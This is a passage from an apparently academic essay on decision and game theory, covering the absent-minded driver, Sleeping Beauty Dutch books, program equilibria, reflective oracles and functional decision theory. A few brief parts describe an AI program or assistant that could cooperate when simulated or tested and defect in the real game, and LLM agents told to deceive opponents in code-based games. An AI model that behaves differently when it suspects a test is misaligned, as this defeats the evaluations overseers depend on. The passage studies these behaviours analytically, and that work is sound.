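Game theorists met the same difficulty in a problem without simulations. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

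Since he can't tell the exits apart, he needs one rule for both. Always exiting gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. If he continues with probability x at each exit, he can expect

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²

The best value of x is 2/3, which brings an average of 4/3.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit and thinks again. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two-thirds of the time. If he believes he is at each in proportion to how often he gets there, the probability that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He now considers a new probability y of continuing, here and at any later exit:

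0.6 × (4y − 3y²) + 0.4 × (y + 4(1 − y))

Keeping y at 2/3 gives 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. The only rule he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages only about 1.19.

His calculation treats the two exits differently. He lets the new rule govern what he will do later, but he keeps the figure of 0.6, which assumes that he followed the old rule earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who changes only his present act and expects to follow the plan if he reaches another exit:

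Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. CDT evaluates acts this way because an act at one exit doesn't cause him to do the same at the other. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry say that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning on the road appealing and decline to choose between them.

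The driver's problem has a similar graph to the simulated version of Newcomb's problem, because in both, one decision rule governs two decisions. Ordinary influence diagrams have trouble representing it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that they, like many other formalisms, assume an agent forgets nothing. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) shows that an agent who has forgotten what he did earlier can have the same graph of events as one who has forgotten whether he acted at all. The difference appears only in the mechanised graph, where the absent-minded agent has a single rule with arrows to both decisions.

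Forgetting also affects whether a game has an equilibrium. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* gives simple two-player games that have no Nash equilibrium when agents randomise separately at each decision. But *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that an equilibrium always exists if agents consider changing only the present act, as CDT recommends.

### Which beliefs go with which theory

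The driver kept to his plan because he combined CDT with a thirder's beliefs, which give each position a probability in proportion to how often he occupies it. The plan takes him past the first exit two-thirds of the time, and in those cases a halfer would give each exit probability one half. His probability of being at the first exit would therefore be 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. Under CDT, his expected payoff would then be 4/3 for exiting and 5/3 for continuing, so he would depart from the plan.

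The coin-tossing predictor shows why the combination matters. Suppose the sure prize is $1,000 and the prize in the opaque box is smaller than the usual $1 million. The table shows how large the opaque-box prize must be for each combination to recommend one-boxing.

| How the player decides | She takes one box if the opaque prize is more than |
|---|---|
| She chooses the plan with the best average, in advance | $2,000 |
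| CDT as a thirder | $2,000 |
| CDT as a halfer | $3,000 |
| EDT as a halfer | $2,000 |
| EDT as a thirder | $1,500 |

If the coin lands tails, there are two instances of the player. A player who uses EDT accounts for both when she evaluates an act, because her act is evidence that the other instance will do the same. A player who uses thirding accounts for both in her probabilities. If she uses EDT and thirding together, she counts the second instance twice, and if she uses neither, she leaves it out.

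Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, reaches the same pairings by asking which versions of Sleeping Beauty a bookmaker could trap into a sure loss. Suppose that Beauty is a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday she accepts a bet that costs her $15 on heads and wins her $15 on tails. Whenever she wakes, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which wins her $10 on heads and costs her $10 on tails. (He adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive.) She accepts, because the odds look even and today's bet doesn't cause her to bet on any other day. But after tails she makes the second bet twice. She loses about $5 either way:

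Heads: −$15 + $10 = −$5

Tails: $15 − 2 × $10 = −$5

A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second bet, because accepting it today is evidence that she accepts it at every waking. A thirder who follows EDT can be made to lose money with different bets. At each waking, she accepts a bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails, because she expects to win twice after tails and also thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. If she has also taken a Sunday bet in the opposite direction from the first Sunday bet, she again loses $5 overall whichever way the coin lands. Briggs proves that no such set of bets can guarantee a loss for thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT.

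*A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) weakens the second half of this result. In its variant of the problem, Beauty's information differs between wakings but is symmetric, so what she does at one waking is evidence about what she does at another. If she follows EDT, a bookmaker can then sell her a set of bets that guarantees she loses money, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

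Cooper and colleagues ask how far the pairing of CDT and thirding extends when nobody literally runs a simulation. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability x, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

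1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority five times out of six, and did the opposite the rest of the time. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven instances of her, six of them simulated.

With these beliefs, CDT allows Dorothea to always defect, to cooperate with probability 0.36, or to cooperate with probability 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best possible policy, with an average of about 2.19, but cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst, with an average of about 1.68. CDT accepts the worst policy because Dorothea can't do better by changing her act in one instance while the other six stay the same. So the right beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT, but they don't ensure that she chooses it.

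Cooper and colleagues prove that if the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, the best plan is always among those CDT accepts. The proof doesn't cover a predictor that always forecasts the more likely act, because the predictor's forecast switches suddenly when one-boxing becomes more likely than two-boxing. They also show that for some sudden changes of this kind, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would lead CDT to accept the best plan.

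### Players who watch their own simulations

So far, only one agent has simulated the other. Kovarik and colleagues consider two players, such as computer programs, who agree to use a device that simulates both of them playing a game. They watch the simulation before playing the game themselves. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who has watched it knows that she is real and that nobody will respond to her choice, so she defects.

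The device works better if the simulated players have one too. Each time somebody is about to play, the device runs a simulation with probability c. The simulated players have a device that works with the same probability, so the simulations nest until a device doesn't run one. The players at the deepest level act first, without having seen anything. Those one level up see what they did and act next, and so on up to the real players, who see every level below them before acting. Only the real players' acts count towards the payoffs. Since each level looks like reality, a player who has watched several simulations can't tell whether someone above is watching her.

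Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts c times as much as the round before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. In the device's game, only the last round's payoff counts, but the players never know which round is last. Each round is c times as likely to be the last as the round before, so it has the same weight as in the repeated game.

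Cooperation is therefore possible for the same reason as in repeated games. Suppose both players follow a "grim trigger" rule: cooperate unless somebody has defected in one of the simulations below, and otherwise defect. Take the payoffs used earlier for identical agents, where mutual cooperation brings 2, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 3. A player who has seen only cooperation gives probability 1 − c to being real. If she is real, defecting brings 3. If she is simulated, the players above will see her defect, and the real players will end up with 1 each. She compares

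Cooperate: 2

Defect: (1 − c) × 3 + c × 1 = 3 − 2c

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when c is one half or more. If the device works 99% of the time, defecting has an expected payoff of only 1.02. For other payoffs, c must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.

Halfers and thirders agree about this calculation because a player knows how many simulations she has watched when she acts, and only one instance of her in any run of the game has watched exactly that many. She may be real or simulated, but unlike the absent-minded driver, she never faces the same decision twice. The argument also doesn't depend on whether CDT or EDT is right, because a simulated player's act causes the players above her to respond.

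The equivalence also brings in the bad equilibria of repeated games. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing her rule alone. Grim trigger can also support extortion. For example, one player could defect whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten, insist that the other still cooperate, and threaten permanent defection if she refuses. If c is high enough, any possible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the other could hold her down to. In some games, these payoffs include outcomes worse for everyone than the equilibria of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the device to help in practice, because players would have to agree to use it and could refuse if they expected to lose.

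Cooperation also depends on the players not finding out that they are real. If they know that the device can run at most four levels of simulation, anyone who has watched four knows she is at the top and defects. Those who have watched three can foresee this, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies to those who have watched fewer. Players might also notice flaws in the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to prevent when a trusted person runs two short programs that each output a sum to donate to charity. It would be much harder if the programs made the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, because the simulation would have to include a convincing copy of the bank.

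## What happens when agents can run or read each other's programs?

In the game from Kovarik and colleagues, an outside device simulated the players. If two programs have to simulate each other themselves, they may never finish. Suppose programs A and B each decide by running the other and copying its answer. To run B, A has to run B's simulation of A, which runs B again, and so on without end. Neither program ever acts, however fast the computers are. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine with its opponent's full design could predict the opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

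A causal graph of the two acts would contain a loop, with the equations A = B and B = A. These equations have two solutions, one where both agents cooperate and one where both defect, but the programs never reach either. The graph omits the calculation that is supposed to produce the acts.

### A predictor and someone who defies it

Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1960s. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) claimed that some choices are unpredictable even if physics is deterministic. He imagined a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she takes. She has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will pick heads, she picks tails. So the predictor's information implies either a false prediction or none.

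She could also toss a coin, but the predictor would then be right half the time. He is always wrong if she works out his prediction and does the opposite. Reversing his prediction before he settles on it doesn't help him, because she works out and defies his final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that Scriven tacitly assumed the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations. Each has to follow the other's calculations, he to predict her choice and she to work out his prediction. Suppose, for example, that each needs more computing steps than the other uses. Then either one can finish against any given opponent, but they can't both finish against each other. If the predictor finishes first, his prediction is correct because the chooser has no time to defy it, but if he doesn't finish, he can only guess.

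The argument still fails if the chooser can calculate for as long as she likes. The predictor can then have unlimited time too, and unless Scriven's premise is true after all, neither of them ever stops, which puts them in the same position as programs A and B. A graph with an arrow from the prediction to the choice shows that she responds to the prediction, but it omits how much each of them can calculate, which determines who succeeds.

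### Why two devices can't each infer the other

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result that doesn't depend on computing time. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), an inference device is anything with a setting X and a conclusion Y, where Y is either 1 (yes) or −1 (no). The setting includes the question the device must answer. One device infers a second if the first has one setting that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion yes?" and another setting that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?"

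Suppose two devices could each infer the other. Put the first in the setting for "Is your conclusion yes?" and the second in the setting for "Is your conclusion no?" Their conclusions then have to satisfy

Y₁ = Y₂ and Y₂ = −Y₁

No pair of values does. These are the equations of matching pennies, with 1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0.

One device can still infer the other. Wolpert gives the example of a grid in which each square holds a purple particle and a yellow one, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setting is the row, and its conclusion is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's setting is the column, and its conclusion is the direction of the yellow particle. Suppose the two particles match everywhere in the first row and differ everywhere in the second. If up means yes, the purple device can answer "Is the yellow particle up?" by using the first row and "Is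 it down?" by using the second. To answer "Is the purple particle up?", the yellow device would need a column where the particles match in every row, but they differ in the second row of every column.

The theorem assumes that the devices are "distinguishable", meaning that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. If something prevented the two clashing settings from occurring together, each device might be able to infer the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates a companion result that doesn't need this assumption but concerns a stronger kind of inference, in which a device can also force the other into any setting.

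The theorem makes no assumptions about determinism, computing power or the order of events. But it applies only when correctness is guaranteed, so it doesn't rule out two agents who usually predict each other correctly. It also requires each device to be able to answer both questions. Two programs that each try only to match the other don't need this ability, so the theorem doesn't rule them out either.

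The result concerns predictors that are part of the world they predict. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish such predictors from an observer outside the universe, whose predictions nothing inside the universe can respond to. Pearl's causal graphs also assume someone outside the system, which hides the problem here because each device is part of what the other has to predict.

### Programs that compare their code

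Programs can avoid the regress by reading each other's code without running it. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and outputs an act. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player gains by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used before, a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. A program often called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits any other program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the two CliqueBots form an equilibrium.

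It is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone from another community might write a slightly different CliqueBot that behaves in the same way, and the two versions would defect against each other.

The players can cooperate like this without an unusual decision theory. The blog post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that a CDT agent can submit such a program because the other program causally responds to the code it reads. The causal graph has arrows from each program, Ã and B̃, to both of their acts, A and B, and it has no cycle.

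A graph with only A and B would omit the arrows from each program to the other's act. It would correctly predict that if someone changed A to defection after the programs had run, B would still be cooperation and A's owner would get 3. But the owner has to choose a program, and would get only 1 by submitting one that defects. This is again the difference between secret and announced interventions, except that here the announcement is the code itself.

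Transparency also makes many other outcomes possible. Cooper and colleagues describe Tennenholtz's general result that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. When players want different outcomes, the result doesn't settle which one they will get. Ralph could submit a program that goes to the boxing match whatever Alice's program contains. Her best reply is a program that goes there too. But she could also submit one that always goes to the opera, and if both submit such programs, they spend the evening apart. According to the blog post, each side in such a bargain has a reason to ignore the other's code, since a player who waits to read it gives up the chance to make the first demand.

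The equilibria also depend on which programs the players may submit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) computes equilibria for fixed libraries of programs, with full or partial transparency, and limits its claims to those libraries.

### Programs that look for a proof

A less fragile program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two FairBots seem to lead to the same regress as before, since each has to prove that the other will cooperate, and the other's choice depends on what it can prove about the first.

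They cooperate nonetheless, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot will then cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The system can check the first two steps, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
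4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.

So the proof exists, both programs find it and both cooperate. A real program must stop searching eventually, but versions of the theorem cover limited searches if the limit is high enough. FairBot can also cooperate with opponents that aren't identical to it, and an opponent that defects can't exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

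The same argument can also lead to defection. Suppose each program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same four steps, with P as "both programs defect", show that they defect, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. In a graph of the acts, this pair and a pair of FairBots would both have the equations A = B and B = A. Which solution occurs depends on what each program tries to prove, which the graph omits.

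*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists programs that look for other proofs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and two copies of it cooperate in equilibrium. Another cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would very probably defect against a program that always defects, so it defects against opponents that cooperate with everyone.

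*Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have formalised this kind of game in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and automated proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. But such proofs require code that one can reason about, and Cooper and colleagues warn that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

### Cooperating now and then without looking

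A program can run its opponent even if it can't prove anything about that opponent. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids the endless regress of programs running each other by sometimes acting without running its opponent. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

If two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on. At every level, the program cooperates at once with probability ε, so the chain ends with probability one. Each level copies the cooperation of the level below it, so both real programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each real program starts a chain of 19 simulated runs on average.

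Now suppose that a player faces this program and submits one that cooperates with probability p each time it runs. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p

The player's average payoff is

p × 2q + (1 − p) × (3q + 1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If ε is below 1/2, the payoff rises with p, so always cooperating is the best reply and yields 2. With ε at 0.05, always defecting yields only 1.10. If ε is above 1/2, defecting is better, because Oesterheld's program cooperates too often without checking. This calculation assumes that the player's program behaves the same way whether or not it is being simulated. If it could tell the difference, it would cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

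A graph of the real acts would omit the simulated ones. The first program runs the second's code and observes the result, but it never observes the second's real act. So if somebody changed the second program's final output by hand, the first would still cooperate. Drawing every run as a separate node would give an acyclic graph, but its length would vary from one game to the next.

### More than two players

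With three players, each program would have to run two others. Cooper and colleagues point out that each run would then start 2(1 − ε) more runs on average. This average is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs could grow forever.

A program could run just one opponent's program, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if they all cooperate. If the second player defects alone, she gets 11. The first player can fine her 3, but that leaves her with 8, which is still more than 6. Her payoff falls to 5 only if the third player defects as well, so the third player's program has to defect as a punishment. If the first player's program runs only the third player's program and finds that it defects, it can't distinguish cheating from punishment of someone else.

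Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, so that the simulated programs reach that number sooner. Every chain then stops at the same point, and each program has access to what all the players did at every earlier level. In effect, the programs create the joint simulation device of Kovarik and colleagues without anyone else having to run it.

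With the shared list, these programs can support the same range of payoffs as the joint simulation device. Without it, simulation can't support everything that comparing code can, and exactly which equilibria remain is an open question. The shared list is an ordinary common cause of the players' acts, but a graph with one node per player would omit it.

### Paying to look

The models so far put no penalty on reading or running another program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets only one player simulate the other, which avoids the regress, and deducts a penalty from the simulator's payoff.

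In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI assistant manage it. If the company has told the assistant to cooperate, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to defect, she loses her savings and the company takes $150,000. When Alice can't simulate the assistant, the company defects with high probability, and she keeps her money in the bank. The company then shares some of the assistant's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see what the assistant will do. The assistant can't tell whether it is running in a test.

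If d is the probability that the company defects, Alice's average payoffs in thousands of dollars are

Trust without looking: 25(1 − d) − 100d

Simulate first: 25(1 − d) − 7

These are equal when d is 0.07. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 whenever Alice trusts it without simulating it, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she does so one time in six. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and the company defects 7% of the time. Alice gains an average of $16,250 and the company $25,000.

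If the fee falls to $3,000, the company's defection rate falls to 3%, but Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she does better by staying out. The old equilibrium, in which Alice keeps her money in the bank, also survives at a fee of $7,000, because paying the programmer isn't worthwhile if the company cooperates less than 28% of the time.

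The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. In another game from Kovařík and colleagues, the payoffs are as follows, with the simulator's first:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for him whatever she does, so she chooses down and gets 2. But if he knows that she always simulates him, he can choose right, since she will see this and reply with up. This raises his payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers hers from 2 to 1.

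Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games. In zero-sum games it benefits only the simulator, and it can harm both players if their cooperation depends on keeping something private. In all these cases, a graph of the ordinary acts omits the decision to simulate. If Alice pays the programmer, her act depends on the assistant's code rather than only on what she expects, so her choice to pay determines whether the graph has an arrow from the code to her act.

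### Language models as players

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Analysing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a tournament the following year gave the programs a safe way to run each other instead.

Language models can write programs and read them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. This task is easier than predicting a program that reads its opponent's code, since the opponent here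 did the same thing every time.

Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent wrote a new program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's current code as they played. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive when it helped.

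The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on the history of play, as tit-for-tat does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. A population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both the honest and the deceptive agents.

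This is weak evidence about program equilibrium. Over ten rounds, agents can reward and punish each other without reading any code, and Kimi K2 had probably learned about tit-for-tat from its training data. A one-round game would be a better test of whether models can cooperate through code alone. One deceptive agent did write a program that simulated its opponent. The program looked one move ahead and assumed that the opponent would reply greedily. It didn't run the opponent's actual code, so it avoided the regress.

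*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has people write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model is used to interpret them and determine the outcome. Two strategies that call for cooperating with similar strategies can therefore lead to cooperation even if their wording differs. A graph of the players' acts would omit the language model, although its interpretation of a vague clause could change both players' acts.

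### Oracles that answer at random

All these programs avoid the regress by limiting what they try to find out. To let agents predict each other fully, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine programs that can consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions such as "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

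The random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to always say yes, making r equal to 1. If r were above 1/2, it would have to always say no, making r equal to 0, so only r = 1/2 is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle exists that is consistent for all such questions at once.

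An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of act 1 − expected utility of act 0 + 1)/2

It then asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and chooses act 1 if the answer is yes. In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and let heads be act 1. The formula gives y for the first player, who wants to match, and 1 − x for the second. If y were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and y would be 0. A y below 1/2 leads to the same kind of contradiction, and so does any x other than 1/2. Both players therefore show heads half the time.

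This is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play one. Their result explains where the randomness in a mixed equilibrium could come from. It also lets an agent treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment, without a separate list of players. But the agents follow causal decision theory, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect even against exact copies of themselves.

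A graph of the acts in matching pennies would show two independent coin tosses, with the right probabilities but not the reason for them. If the second player faced a program that always showed heads, its query to the oracle would be different, and it would always show tails. The oracle can't simply go into the graph as an earlier common cause, because its answers depend on what the programs do, and what the programs do depends on its answers.

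No ordinary program can work as a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses oracles that are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answers until they are correct, though there may be no way to tell when it has finished. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a set of strategies for players who learn about each other over time. Each player's beliefs assign some probability to what the others actually do, which game theorists call a grain of truth, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

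The same paper expresses doubt that anything could justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. The assumption matters most when a game has several equilibria. If two players want their coins to match, one reflective oracle may lead both to show heads and another may lead both to show tails. Players who consulted different oracles could then fail to match, even though each oracle's answers would be consistent on their own.

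## Can logical facts be put into the graph as causes?

Agents that use a reflective oracle follow causal decision theory (CDT), so they defect even against exact copies of themselves. Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids this by changing what the agent intervenes on. It adds a variable to the graph for the output of the agent's calculation, and the agent chooses as if it were setting that variable. FDT agents do better against copies and predictors, but it is hard to say what the new variable's arrows mean or how to find out where they go.

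### A variable for the output of a function

In the two-calculator example, Yudkowsky added a node for the answer to the sum, with an arrow to each calculator. His timeless decision theory of 2010 treats choices in the same way. An agent's way of deciding is a function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. The function's output becomes a logical variable, which stands for the result of an abstract computation wherever it runs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the idea into FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Levinstein and Soares presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

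The logical variable F has arrows to the agent's act, the acts of her copies, and any prediction based on an accurate model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from correlation. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris shows, a different answer on the screen would have meant a different number on the page. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent takes account of dependences like the scribe's and ignores coincidences like the matching colours.

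### The twins in two graphs

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, with the payoffs used before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Let A be the agent's act, O the other's act, U the agent's payoff and S the source code they share. The physical graph factorises as

Pr(S, A, O, U) = Pr(S) × Pr(A | S) × Pr(O | S) × Pr(U | A, O)

The logical graph has F in place of S:

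Pr(F, A, O, U) = Pr(F) × Pr(A | F) × Pr(O | F) × Pr(U | A, O)

The two graphs have the same shape. The verdicts differ because CDT and FDT intervene in different places:

| | CDT, physical graph | FDT, logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| Variable the agent sets | Her own act, A | The function's output, F |
| Term this deletes | Pr(A ∣ S) | Pr(F) |
| What the other program does | Cooperates with probability p in either case | The same as the agent |
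| Value of cooperating | 2p | 2 |
| Value of defecting | 2p + 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation | Defect | Cooperate |

A CDT agent can't get the same result by setting S, because the code is already written and copied by the time she chooses. FDT leaves the code as it is and varies only the code's output.

The other program need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The logical graph then needs a noise variable with an arrow to O. Setting F to cooperation gives an average payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and setting it to defection gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

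EDT gives the same numbers as FDT in all these cases. The two differ when a correlation does not come from anyone computing the agent's function. Cheryl's migraines do not depend on how she decides, so the graph has an arrow from F to her eating the banana but none from F to the migraine. FDT therefore recommends that she eat the banana, even though it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

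A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein separates the two theories more sharply, because EDT goes wrong in it even with self-knowledge. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether this is true. If the house is sound and she would pay, or if it has termites and she would refuse, he sends her a letter explaining all this and asking for $1,000. Otherwise he sends nothing.

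Once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, and refusing is proof that it has termites. EDT therefore tells her to pay, however well she knows her own mind. But paying does nothing about termites. If t is the chance that she has them, the average costs are

Would pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Would refuse: t × $1,000,000

FDT recommends refusing, because F has an arrow to the prediction, which determines whether the letter comes, but no arrow to the termites. CDT also recommends refusing.

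### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A fixed program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers. If the twins' function returns "cooperate", then evaluating do(F = defect) means working out what would happen if a mathematical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

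The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it makes sense to suppose FDT recommends something other than what it does. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, we could derive from the supposition that it recommends two that the opaque box would be empty, that it would be full, and that it would contain a round square.

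The graph offers some protection, because an intervention replaces the equation for F and recalculates only the variables downstream, so the contradiction doesn't spread to everything else. But whoever drew the graph has already decided which facts depend on F, and the supposition itself provides no basis for that decision.

Schwarz also argues that the resulting probabilities are incoherent. An agent who supposes that her function returns a different output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, yet arithmetic entails that the function does not return that output. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference, applies to FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

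It is also unclear what happens to the function's other outputs when we imagine changing one. Suppose that it cooperates with a copy both when lone defection yields 3 and when it yields 3.50. If we imagine that it defects in the first game, it might also defect in the second. The advantages of an act in one problem could then affect what FDT recommends in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people reason about such things all the time. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent's task is also narrower, since she only needs to know how other people's predictions and actions would differ. The comparison with mathematicians works well while she hasn't worked out what her function returns, because as far as she knows it could return either answer, just as either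 product was possible as far as the observer of the calculators knew. The comparison is less useful for an agent who has already proved what she will do.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which she imagines deciding by a different function. But the predictor studied her actual function, so she would also have to imagine that everyone who models her expects that function to behave like the new one, which brings back the original difficulty.

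### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent can go wrong, even in a very easy problem, if it has no ready-made graph and tries to prove for itself what depends on its choice. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whichever bill it takes.

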